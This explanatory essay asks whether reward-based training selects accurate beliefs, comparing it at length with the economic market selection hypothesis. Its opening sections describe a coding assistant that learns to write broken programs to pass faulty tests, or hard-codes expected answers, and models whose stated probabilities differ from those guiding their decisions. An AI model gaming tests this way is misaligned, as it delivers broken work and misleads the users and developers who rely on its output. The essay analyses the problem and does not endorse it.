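# Does selection pressure in learning favor accurate beliefs or merely rewarded ones?

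## What does it mean for learning to select a belief?

In training by reward, an artificial intelligence system acts, a scoring procedure assigns a number to the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Economists have long studied a similar process in markets, where traders who bet well gain money, and with it influence over prices, at the expense of those who bet badly. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that trading transfers wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs until the others no longer affect prices. Whether anything similar holds for training by reward depends on whether reward favors accurate beliefs or merely whichever beliefs lead to high scores.

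Accurate beliefs and rewarded beliefs can differ even in an ordinary case. Suppose a coding assistant learns from automated tests. Each task comes with a written specification and a set of tests, and the assistant earns one point when its program passes. In five of every hundred tasks, the tests mistakenly require something that the specification rules out. The assistant has two rules of thumb about what users want. The first is that they want what the specification describes, and the second is that they want whatever makes the tests pass. On 95 tasks, both rules lead to the same program. On the other five, the first rule leads to a correct program that earns no point, and the second leads to a broken program that earns one. Following the accurate rule therefore earns 95 points per hundred tasks, while following the sometimes false one earns 100.

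A policy is a system's complete way of choosing: for each situation, a probability for every action it could take. In a neural network the policy depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters, and no engineer writes the rules of thumb by hand. They form during training. Such a rule is a component, meaning an internal heuristic, sub-policy or circuit whose influence on behavior can grow or shrink, and its weight is the amount of influence it has on the output. (Engineers also use "weight" for a single network parameter, which is a different thing.)

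In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe how reward changes a component's influence, using the example of a circuit that makes a system more likely to grab trash when trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns a high reward, the algorithm makes grabbing more likely by strengthening whatever inside the network pushed toward that action, including the trash circuit. In the coding assistant, the second rule might at first determine the output on one faulty test in ten. Those attempts earn a point and the other nine earn nothing, so each update makes the rewarded output a little more likely next time. The algorithm never compares either rule with what users want.

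### Four things called a belief

"Belief" can refer to several things in such a system. The most visible is a stated probability, the number the assistant gives when asked how likely it is that the user wants a given program.

Many systems that learn from reward also contain a value estimate, a running prediction of how much reward will follow from an action. In the simplest scheme the algorithm moves the estimate V a small fraction a of the way toward the reward r that has just arrived:

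V ← V + a(r − V)

On the faulty tasks, the estimate for satisfying the tests rises toward 1 and the estimate for following the specification falls toward 0. Both are correct estimates of reward, but they don't show what the user had in mind.

A belief can also be an internal representation, meaning a pattern of activity in the network that differs between true and false claims and that later computation uses. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking there for the beliefs of language models. Researchers can't pay a language model for good forecasts, as economists do to learn what people believe, but they can inspect all of its internal states. They usually use a probe, a small separate program that tries to tell true sentences from false ones using only the network's internal activity. Because a probe may succeed by detecting some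 other property that correlates with truth, Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the representation be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and that the model use it in working out what to write.

A model's behavior can also imply a belief. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses one point otherwise. For someone who cares only about average points, the bet is worth taking when pr − (1 − p) is positive, that is, when the probability p exceeds 1/(r + 1). Accepting at r = 4 and refusing at r = 2 therefore implies a probability between 20% and 33%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether one hidden number per case can account for a language model's answers to sixteen questions and decisions, many of them of this kind. It covers a range of models and 500 cases across three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party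 game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. One number per case largely accounted for the most capable models' answers. The number inferred from some answers put the rest in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single number accounted less well for weak models' answers, and many of these models required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was worded as a bet. The test measures only consistency, so a model with a steady but false belief would pass it.

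*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar divide among philosophers. Representationalists focus on the inner representation that constitutes a belief, while dispositionalists define belief by its correspondence to behavior. Studying selection doesn't require picking a side, but the difference matters because reward selects among components by what they do. A stated probability is behavior, so a training scheme that scores such statements can change them directly (which schemes favor honest statements is a separate question). The implied belief is a summary of behavior, so it changes whenever behavior does. Reward strengthens or weakens an internal representation only through the actions it helps produce, so a representation that never affects an output is not selected for or against. Value estimates are a mixed case. The algorithm corrects them against the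 reward received instead of selecting among rival estimates, but they affect the policy only through the actions they favor.

Behavior on the training tasks therefore cannot show whether an assistant that satisfies a faulty test has a false belief about what the user wants, or a true belief and a preference for passing tests. Mallen and Shlegeris describe nearly the same case, in which a model trained on erroneous tests might hard-code the expected answers because it wants to, or because it believes the developers want it to. Both versions earn the same reward. One would expect them to behave differently only if the developers later convinced the model that they did not want such code, since this would remove only the second version's reason for writing it.

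In current models, how far the senses of belief differ in practice depends on how capable the model is. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the information the model was using, also knowing the decision should not help an observer guess the true diagnosis. It did help, though only slightly for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that, in the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports a wider gap on a related question. When researchers asked a model to state the probabilities of its own choices, the resulting demand curve differed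 markedly from the one its actual choices implied. These experiments compared answers from already trained models and did not vary the training. Yamin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could teach a model to report distorted probabilities while other quantities govern its decisions.

Some skeptics would end the inquiry here because they think a language model only predicts sequences of words and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a network reaches it. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. The reply seems right. Accurate beliefs can arise even when the training objective does not include truth, because truth is often useful. But this gives no reason to expect accurate beliefs on the faulty tests, where accurate answers lose a point.

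### Accuracy and calibration

A false belief can be good for the person who has it. It might bring confidence in the kitchen, to take an example from *Are language models rational?* (2024), and it would still be defective as a belief, simply because it is false. Comparing what a belief earns with how true it is requires a measure of distance from the truth, and the literature on markets uses relative entropy. If outcome s has true probability p(s) and a belief gives it probability q(s), the relative entropy is

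I(p, q) = Σ p(s) ln[p(s) / q(s)]

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. It is the average log-probability that the belief loses, per observation, by differing from the true distribution. As Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, note, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the belief is correct.

Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and a person who believes the probability is 0.6. The relative entropy is

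0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.108 − 0.086 ≈ 0.022

The loss per toss is tiny, but it accumulates. After 1,000 tosses the average gap in log-probability is about 21.6, which corresponds to the correct belief giving the observed sequence more than two billion times the probability that the mistaken one gave it. Errors of equal size can produce different losses. A belief of 0.8 is also off by 0.1, but its relative entropy is about 0.028. A belief of exactly 1 has infinite relative entropy, because it gives tails a probability of zero and the coin will eventually land tails.

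Relative entropy is also one way to measure a component's weight. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest, as an illustration, disabling the component and computing the relative entropy between the action probabilities with and without it. If disabling a component doesn't change those probabilities, it has no weight in that situation, however accurate it is.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Suppose a town has 50 cloudy days and 50 clear days, and rain falls on 40 of the cloudy days and 10 of the clear ones. Anna says 50% every day. She is calibrated, because rain falls on half of all days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Ben says 80% on cloudy days and 20% on clear ones, so he is also calibrated and much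 more accurate. Carla says 90% on cloudy days and 10% on clear ones, so she is overconfident and therefore miscalibrated. Her forecasts are still closer than Anna's to the true daily chances, with a relative entropy of about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for Anna and zero for Ben. A training method could therefore improve a system's calibration while making it less informative, or the reverse.

You can't tell from either property whether a forecast is sincere. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs. Carla, for example, may carry an umbrella exactly as often as someone who really believed the chance of rain was 90%.

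### Selection without understanding

The economic argument was first about firms and only later about beliefs. Critics of the standard theory of the firm had objected that managers lack the information and tools to calculate how to maximize profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) accepted much of the objection and tried to show that economists don't need to assume managers can do this. He argued that firms survive if they realize profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result.

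Alchian imagines thousands of travelers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where travelers will still be moving a day later, although none of them knew anything about gasoline. If the supplies move to another road, a different group keeps going. Onlookers might call the survivors wise. Alchian also borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. Long success is therefore weak evidence of foresight until one knows how many started. Similarly, a component with a large weight at the end of training may have gained that weight from a few lucky early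 rewards.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, applied the argument more boldly. Leaves grow densest where there is most sun, and we can predict this well by assuming that each leaf tries to maximize its light, even though leaves calculate nothing. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they maximized expected returns, because businesses whose habits happen to match that behavior prosper and expand, while others lose resources. He held that a businessman's report that he prices at average cost, for example, does not test this hypothesis. In the terms used for the coding assistant, his claim was about implied beliefs, not stated ones.

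Economists then applied the argument to investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces this step to Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner in the 1960s. Cootner reasoned that traders who consistently forecast prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would have more influence on prices and move them closer to true values. This was the first time in this line of work that selection clearly acted on beliefs.

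Tjalling Koopmans objected to Friedman's version in 1957. He argued that if natural selection is the real reason to assume that firms maximize profits, economists should model the selection process itself, since it may lead to maximization only in certain circumstances. Much later, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner did so for firms with uncertain earnings. Blume and Easley report that in this model, firms that maximize expected discounted dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following some other policies have a chance of lasting forever.

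Alchian also described a more basic limit on selection. A firm needs to do better only than its actual competitors, not an ideal firm, just as the prize in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf." How common a behavior becomes depends on the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried, and Alchian saw little reason to assume that the best behaviors are also the most likely to be tried. Training by reward also depends on what gets tried. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and reward then acts on the tendencies it has acquired. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that many current models probably finish training without certain kinds of cheating that reward would have favored, because the models never tried them. Similarly, an accurate rule goes unrewarded if it never influences an action during training.

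In the simplest market that Blume and Easley analyze, wealth flows to the trader whose belief has the lowest relative entropy from the truth, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose only two people trade on the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, one believing the probability is 0.6 and the other 0.8. The first ends up with essentially all the wealth, because the relative entropy is 0.022 for the first belief and 0.028 for the second. The market's price for a claim that pays one dollar on heads then settles at 60 cents, and further trading between them never brings it to the accurate price of 70 cents.

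## When do markets drive out inaccurate traders?

The coin market whose price settled at 60 cents is a version of Blume and Easley's example of how trading selects among beliefs. Each round ends in one of two states, A or B. State A occurs with the same probability p every time, whatever happened before. Before each round, traders can buy a security that pays a dollar if A occurs and another that pays a dollar if B occurs. Economists call these Arrow securities. A market with one for every possible state is complete, because traders can bet on each outcome separately. Trader i always believes that A has probability qᵢ.

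The traders have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Each round they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on consumption and invest the rest. If the A security costs π and the B security costs 1 − π, a trader with belief q chooses the fraction x to put into A that maximizes

q ln(x/π) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − π)]

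The logarithms turn the prices into separate constants that don't depend on x, so prices don't affect the choice, and the maximum is at x = q. Someone who thinks A has a 60% chance puts 60% of the investment into A, whatever its price. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) say in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that such a trader should "bet its beliefs." Gamblers call this policy the Kelly criterion, the rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets.

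These bets determine the price. Call the total amount invested one dollar, so that there is one unit of each security to buy. If trader i holds the share wᵢ of the wealth, total spending on the A security is the sum of wᵢqᵢ over all traders, and this must equal the price of the single unit:

π = Σ wᵢqᵢ

The price is therefore an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Trader i buys wᵢqᵢ/π units of the A security, so if A occurs, the trader's new share of wealth is wᵢqᵢ/π. If B occurs, it is wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/(1 − π).

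Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and three equally rich traders believe it is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The A security costs 73.3 cents in the first round, and the traders' wealth then changes as follows.

| Belief about A | Share before | Share if A occurs | Share if B occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33.3% | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 40.9% | 12.5% |

The trader who believes 0.6 gains the most from this round on average, about 2.3%, because the A security is overpriced at 73.3 cents and this trader bets against it most heavily. The trader who is right gains 0.6% on average. But wealth multiplies from round to round, so long-run wealth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor rather than the average gain. If these prices held for ten rounds, with A occurring seven times and B three times, the 0.6-believer would lose 17% of the initial stake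 and the correct trader would gain 3%.

Comparing two traders removes the price altogether. When A occurs, the ratio of trader i's wealth to trader j's is multiplied by qᵢ/qⱼ, and when B occurs, by (1 − qᵢ)/(1 − qⱼ). Taking logarithms and averaging over the true probabilities gives

expected change in ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) per round = I(p, qⱼ) − I(p, qᵢ)

where I is relative entropy, the average log-probability that a belief loses by being wrong. The three traders' relative entropies are 0, 0.022 and 0.154. After 200 rounds, the expected log ratio of the correct trader's wealth to the 0.6-believer's is 4.3, which corresponds to being about 75 times as rich. Against the 0.9-believer it is 30.7, or about 22 trillion times as rich. In a run where A occurs exactly 140 times, the price ends at 69.9 cents. Luck can still reverse the order of the two closest traders at this stage. If A occurs 130 times or fewer,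 which has a probability of about 7%, the 0.6-believer is ahead.

### The market as a Bayesian learner

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what was observed, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rule for wealth shares does the same calculation. Suppose an observer initially gives one-third probability to each of three hypotheses, that the chance of A is 0.7, 0.6 or 0.9. After seeing A once, the observer should assign them 31.8%, 27.3% and 40.9%, the same numbers as in the table. The observer's forecast for the next round also equals the market price. Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner, although none of its traders learns anything.

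Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated a prediction market with 100 equally rich traders whose fixed beliefs about the probability of an event were spread at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred ten times, wealth was concentrated among traders whose beliefs were near 2/3. The share of wealth held at each belief almost exactly matched the probability a Bayesian would have given that belief after starting out considering every value equally likely. Over 150 rounds, the market price closely followed the observed frequency of the event.

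They also proved a guarantee that holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. It measures forecasts by log loss, the sum over rounds of −ln of the probability given to what actually happened. The market price's log loss can never exceed trader i's by more than ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's initial share of the wealth. With three equally rich traders, the price's log loss over the whole history is therefore at most ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the best trader's. The bound holds because the log of a trader's share grows by exactly the price's log loss minus the trader's, and no share can grow beyond 1.

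### Accuracy against patience

So far every trader has spent the same fraction of wealth each round. In general this depends on the trader's discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the trader values consumption next round compared with consumption now. A trader with logarithmic utility spends the fraction 1 − β and invests the rest, so patient traders build up wealth faster. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

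survival index = ln β − I(p, q)

A trader vanishes if their share of consumption, and with it their share of wealth, goes to zero in the long run. Otherwise, the trader survives. By the theorem, every trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

By this index, an accurate trader can lose to a less accurate but more patient one. If the correct trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and the 0.6-believer has one of 0.999, their indices are ln 0.97 ≈ −0.030 and ln 0.999 − 0.0216 ≈ −0.023. The 0.6-believer's index is higher, so the correct trader vanishes and the price converges to 60 cents. In each round the correct trader wins about 2.2% from the other through better bets, but consumes 3% of its wealth while the other consumes 0.1%. After 1,000 rounds the 0.6-believer is typically about 2,600 times as rich. The correct trader would need a discount factor above roughly 0.978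 to win. Patience can't make up for every error, though. The 0.9-believer loses 0.154 per round to inaccuracy, so it would lose even to this impatient correct trader at any discount factor below 1.

### The general theorems

Logarithmic utility makes the example easy to solve, and early results seemed to depend on it. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone follows the same savings rule, traders who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody invests that way, the winners need not be the traders with the most accurate beliefs, because portfolios depend on risk aversion as well as beliefs. When both securities cost 50 cents, for example, a trader who correctly believes 0.7 but is twice as averse to risk as a logarithmic trader puts only about 60% into A. A logarithmic trader who wrongly believes 0.6 would place the same bet, so if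 the two save equally, the accurate belief brings no advantage in that round.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. Among traders with equal discount factors, those who make accurate predictions then prosper most, whatever their attitudes to risk, and those who make inaccurate ones are driven out. Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, explains that "accurate" here means that the trader's probabilities for all future events, including events that take forever to settle, come arbitrarily close to the true ones. Even small errors will therefore drive a trader out if they shrink too slowly. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and in round t a trader gives heads the probability 1 − 1/t. The trader's forecasts for the next toss become nearly perfect, but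 in every round the trader is also certain that tails will appear eventually, which is false. If the trader bet on these beliefs from the second round on against someone who knew the truth, and both started with equal wealth, the trader would have only a thousandth of the other's wealth by round 1,000.

Sandroni also showed that when nobody becomes accurate, a trader vanishes if their long-run average relative entropy, adjusted for patience, is worse than another trader's. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended these results to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Competitive trading in complete markets always leads to such an allocation. Blume and Easley proved that discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive.

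The results rest on the following assumptions:

- Markets are complete, or trading somehow reaches a Pareto-optimal allocation anyway.
- The total endowment, meaning everything available to consume in a round, always stays below some fixed ceiling and above some fixed floor greater than zero. Every trader receives some of it.
- There are finitely many traders. They live forever and take prices as given, ignoring any effect that their own trades have on them.
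- Each trader maximizes expected utility under his or her own beliefs, adding up utility round by round with a constant discount factor.
- Utility rises with consumption, but by less and less, and an extra unit becomes valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Traders never give zero probability to something that can happen. Anyone who did would eventually lose everything.
- The true probabilities are fixed from outside. The economist Norman points out that both theorems take the true path of the economy as given, so what traders believe cannot change what happens.
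- For accuracy alone to decide who survives, all traders must have the same discount factor.

The simple survival index above also requires that the states be independent draws from one distribution and that every trader believe they are. Blume and Easley give a similar index for processes in which the next state depends on the current one. That index uses the average relative entropy of the trader's next-round forecast, with each current state weighted by how often it occurs.

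For prices to match the true probabilities, some trader with correct beliefs must also be among those with the highest index, and the total endowment must be constant. If there were less to consume in state B than in state A, traders would pay extra for a security that pays in B, and its price would exceed the probability of B even if everyone agreed on the odds.

Blume and Easley's later review, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), shortens the list to three conditions: complete markets, a common discount factor and bounded total consumption. The market selection hypothesis can fail if any of these is missing. The 2006 article also gave a condition for a trader to vanish when traders both learn and differ in patience, but Massari's *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013) showed by counterexample that this condition is wrong. The error doesn't affect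 the survival index for traders with fixed beliefs.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

It is surprising that caution plays no role in survival, since it clearly affects how people bet. The explanation comes from comparing what two traders consume after the same history. In a complete market each trader can buy consumption for any possible future, and will keep buying until the last unit is worth exactly its price. The two traders face the same prices, so prices drop out when one trader's condition is divided by the other's. What remains is

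uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = k × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × Pⱼ/Pᵢ

Here cᵢ is trader i's consumption after t rounds, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is the value to trader i of one more unit of consumption. Pᵢ is the probability that trader i originally gave to the whole history that occurred, and k is a constant that depends on initial wealth.

Only patience and beliefs can make the right-hand side grow or shrink over time. If trader i is less accurate than trader j and equally patient, Pⱼ/Pᵢ grows without limit, so the ratio on the left must too. Trader j can't consume more than the total endowment, which has a ceiling, so the denominator, the value to j of an extra unit, stays above some positive minimum. The numerator must therefore go to infinity, which happens only if trader i's consumption goes to zero.

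The shape of the utility function still affects how fast this happens. In the example with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6, the correct trader would typically consume about 75 times as much as the other after 200 rounds if both had logarithmic utility. If both were twice as averse to risk, they would bet less against each other, and the factor would be about nine. The argument depends on the ceiling on the endowment as much as on the utility functions. Without the ceiling, trader j's consumption could grow so much that an extra unit became nearly worthless, and the ratio on the left could go to infinity while trader i still had plenty to consume.

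### Traders who learn

The equation above also applies to real traders, who revise their beliefs. The probability that such a trader gives to a complete history is the product of the forecasts made along the way. The outcome depends on the total log-probability lost over the whole history, including the early rounds when the trader knew little.

A Bayesian trader who considers a short list of models, one of them true, loses very little. If the list has three models and the trader starts by treating them as equally likely, the trader gives any history at least a third of the probability that the true model gives it. This trader always keeps at least a third as much wealth as an opponent who has known the truth from the start and has the same initial wealth and patience. Easley and colleagues show that such a Bayesian survives in general.

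By contrast, when a trader has to estimate quantities that could take any value in a range, the error remaining after t rounds adds about 1/(2t) in relative entropy per round for each quantity. This amount shrinks, but its sum grows without limit, roughly as ½ ln t. A trader with d quantities to estimate therefore falls behind by about (d/2) ln t. This is why Blume and Easley found that, among equally patient Bayesians whose prior beliefs include the truth, the market selects those with fewer parameters to estimate. In the version of the theorem that Beker gives, the simpler learner's models must be among those the more complex learner considers.

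*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) gives an example in which two Bayesians forecast the tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. One assumes the bias is fixed and estimates a single number, the chance of heads. The other allows for each toss to depend on the previous one, so it estimates two numbers, the chance of heads after heads and after tails. Both end up with correct forecasts, but the second vanishes from the market because it uses some of the evidence to learn that its two numbers are equal.

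This kind of selection is very slow. The wealth ratio between the two learners grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so after 10,000 rounds the simpler learner is ahead by a factor of around 100. Over the same period, a trader who kept believing 0.6 when the truth was 0.7 would typically fall behind a correct trader by a factor with 94 digits. The slow selection also matters much less for prices, because both learners' forecasts are nearly right long before one of them is driven out. However, having fewer parameters is an advantage only if the truth is among the models the learner considers. A Bayesian who leaves it out comes to believe the closest model considered, and from then on loses a constant amount per round to anyone who is right.

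### When nobody is right

If all the traders are wrong but equally patient, the least wrong belief sets the price, as it did in the market with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8. Trading can even make a correct price worse. If those two traders start with equal wealth, the first price is the average of their beliefs, 70 cents, which matches the true probability. Wealth then shifts to the trader who believes 0.6, and the price falls toward 60 cents.

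The "least wrong" trader is the one whose belief has the lowest relative entropy, which may not be the belief closest in percentage points. When the true probability is 0.7, a trader who believes 0.79 is off by 0.09 and has a relative entropy of 0.0223. A trader who believes 0.6 is off by 0.10 but has a relative entropy of 0.0216, and so ends up with all the wealth. The overconfident trader loses by keeping too little money for the rounds when B occurs.

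Blume and Easley open *The Market Organism* (2006) with a fund manager's remark that the stock market "knows better than the analysts do." They reply that selection alone makes the market only as accurate as its fittest trader. Prices might be more accurate if traders also learned from one another, but the model excludes such learning to isolate the effect of selection.

Selection also doesn't always settle on one belief. If the trader who believes 0.6 faces an equally patient trader who believes about 0.789, their relative entropies are equal and neither has a long-run advantage. Their relative wealth drifts by chance, and each repeatedly comes close to owning everything. The price keeps moving between 60 and 78.9 cents, passing through the correct value of 70 cents but never settling there or anywhere else. If there are four or more possible states and traders differ in patience, even a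 trader with correct beliefs who ties for the highest index can vanish, because whichever way chance runs, some other trader's errors fit the recent outcomes better.

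## When do inaccurate traders survive or win?

The theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley depend on the assumptions listed earlier. Economists have since dropped several of these assumptions one at a time, and have often found that a trader with wrong beliefs may survive, or may even drive out a trader with accurate beliefs.

### Incomplete markets

An accurate trader profits from an inaccurate one only if the two can bet on what they disagree about. In an incomplete market, some of those bets don't exist. Blume and Easley give an example in which this ruins the accurate trader. Two equally rich traders have no income and live off a single asset, which they buy from a third trader. Money put into the asset doubles every round. One of the two knows this, while the other always expects it to triple.

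Both traders have the same discount factor and the same utility function, which makes a trader save more when the expected return is higher. With the numbers in the example, someone who expects money to multiply by R saves R/8 of wealth. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter and the optimist three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, because there is only one thing to buy, so the optimist's wealth grows by a factor of 3/2 relative to the other's in every round. Of the wealth the two hold between them, the accurate trader's share in round t is

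1 / (1 + (3/2)^(t−1))

It falls from 50% in the first round to 40% in the second and 1.7% in the eleventh. The optimist consumes less than they would if they knew the truth, and so builds up wealth.

Adding one more security would reverse the outcome. In the formal version there are two possible states, and money put into the asset doubles in the first and triples in the second. Only the first state occurs, but the optimist is certain of the second. The optimist would sell a security that pays only in the first state, thinking it worthless, and the accurate trader would collect on it every round. With beliefs this extreme, the market with this security added may have no equilibrium. Blume and Easley's 2006 article avoids the problem with a similar example in which each trader gives both states some probability. Adding the security then makes the market complete, and the optimist vanishes.

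False beliefs can also be harmless to a trader in an incomplete market, where traders can't bet on every outcome separately. Suppose tomorrow may be dry, rainy or snowy, and the only securities pay on "dry" and "not dry." Two traders who both give dry weather a 50% chance will trade identically, even if one thinks snow almost impossible and the other thinks it likely, provided that their other income is the same in rain and snow. Coury and Sciubba (2009) generalize this in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, proving that for any trader who survives in an incomplete market, some false belief would have led to the same trades and the same survival. They also construct markets where a trader who is wrong and less patient than an accurate rival survives, and where prices would change if this trader learned the truth. In a complete market, by contrast, a survivor with worse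 beliefs has to be more patient.

Blume and Easley note, citing Sandroni, that incomplete markets still favor traders who have correct beliefs and logarithmic utility. Traders with logarithmic utility save the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expect, so an optimist with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor can't out-save an accurate trader.

### Fixed savings and offsetting errors

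In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, each trader follows a fixed rule for how much to save and how to divide the investment. A trader who saves at least as much as anyone else and divides the investment according to the true probabilities can't be beaten. But an accurate trader who divides it in some other way can lose to an inaccurate one.

In the coin-like market where state A has a probability of 0.7, suppose an outside bookmaker keeps both securities at 50 cents. Two traders invest the same fixed fraction of their wealth each round, and both are half as averse to risk as a logarithmic trader. One correctly believes the probability is 0.7 and, because of this low risk aversion, puts about 84% of the investment into A, well above the 70% that makes wealth grow fastest. The other wrongly believes it is 0.604 and, with the same risk aversion, puts 70% into A. The accurate trader's log wealth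 grows by 0.016 per round before consumption, and the inaccurate trader's by 0.082. After 100 rounds, the inaccurate trader is typically about 740 times as rich as the accurate one.

Accurate traders can also lose when traders set the prices. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility who believes A has a 65% chance owns nearly everything, so the A security costs about 65 cents. A correct trader who is only a third as averse to risk would put 79% of their wealth into A and lose about 1.5% per round relative to the richer trader.

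The assumption missing here is that traders choose how much to save. Blume and Easley's later survey includes a model of repeated bets at even odds in which they do, and its formulas change the result for the two bold traders above. The accurate one sees better opportunities and so saves about 11% more each round, which outweighs the worse portfolio. If both have risk aversion γ (1 for a logarithmic trader) and discount factor β, a trader with belief q ends a round in which A occurs with wealth multiplied by (2βq)^(1/γ), and similarly for B. The average gap in log growth between traders i and j is then

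[I(p, qⱼ) − I(p, qᵢ)] / γ

so the trader with the lower relative entropy always wins. The attitude to risk affects both the portfolio and the savings rate, and the two effects combine so that only accuracy determines the winner.

### Growing economies

The proof that risk attitudes don't matter used a ceiling on the total endowment. Blume and Easley work out what happens without one, when the economy grows at a steady rate g and each trader has constant risk aversion γ. Apart from a term that is the same for everyone, the survival index becomes

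ln β − I(p, q) − γg

Suppose the economy grows by 2% per round and two equally patient traders disagree about a state whose true probability is 0.7. One is correct and has a risk aversion of 3, so the new term gives this trader a penalty of 0.06. The other believes the probability is 0.6 and has logarithmic utility, which gives a penalty of 0.022 for inaccuracy and 0.02 for growth, or 0.042 in total. The inaccurate trader wins because the total penalty is smaller, and would do so in this example at any growth rate above about 1.1%. In a shrinking economy, the new term has the opposite sign and favors the more risk-averse trader.

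Blume and Easley point out that the same calculation applies when nothing is uncertain, so risk has little to do with this. In this kind of utility function, a high γ also means that extra consumption loses its value quickly as a person gets richer, so someone who expects to be richer later consumes more now and saves less. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, similarly finds that survival depends on an index combining accuracy, patience and risk aversion. Yan also finds that if all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive in the limit.

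That last result need not hold when people consume only once. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) studies two traders with identical preferences who share a stock that pays a single dividend at a distant date. One knows the dividend's average growth rate, and the other is wrong about it. If both have logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader never survives. But if both are twice as risk-averse as that, and the dividend's true growth is 12% per period with 18% volatility, the equations imply that an optimist who believes growth is between 12% and about 18.5% eventually owns almost everything. Risk-averse traders demand a high expected return for holding the stock, so holding more of it makes a trader's wealth grow faster in the long run, and the optimist holds more. The accurate trader cannot catch up by saving more, because neither trader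 consumes anything before the end.

In a later paper on traders who differ only in their beliefs, Kogan, Ross and colleagues proved that the market selection hypothesis holds when either the endowment or relative risk aversion is bounded, and that this result can't be extended much further.

Their 2003 paper also showed that wrong beliefs can affect prices after the traders who hold them have lost nearly all their wealth. In one example with logarithmic utility, the economy lasts 400 periods and one trader is very pessimistic. By period 100 the accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock's volatility is about 90%, compared with 18% if either trader were alone. The pessimist has bet on disasters, which are unlikely but strongly affect the stock's price because consumption would be so scarce in them. With this degree of pessimism, the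 effect on prices lasts for about a third of the economy's life, regardless of its length.

Traders can also survive without affecting prices. Blume and Easley describe work by Condie on traders who dislike unknown odds and judge each portfolio by the worst probabilities they consider possible. If the total endowment is constant, these traders can keep their wealth by holding a riskless portfolio, while a trader with correct beliefs sets the prices.

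### Recursive preferences

Standard utility functions add up the value of consumption round by round, so a single number, γ, measures both risk aversion and reluctance to let consumption vary over time. Epstein–Zin (or recursive) preferences separate the two, using γ for the first and another number, ρ, for the second. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that when γ exceeds ρ, less accurate traders survive or take over for a broad range of plausible parameter values, even in complete markets.

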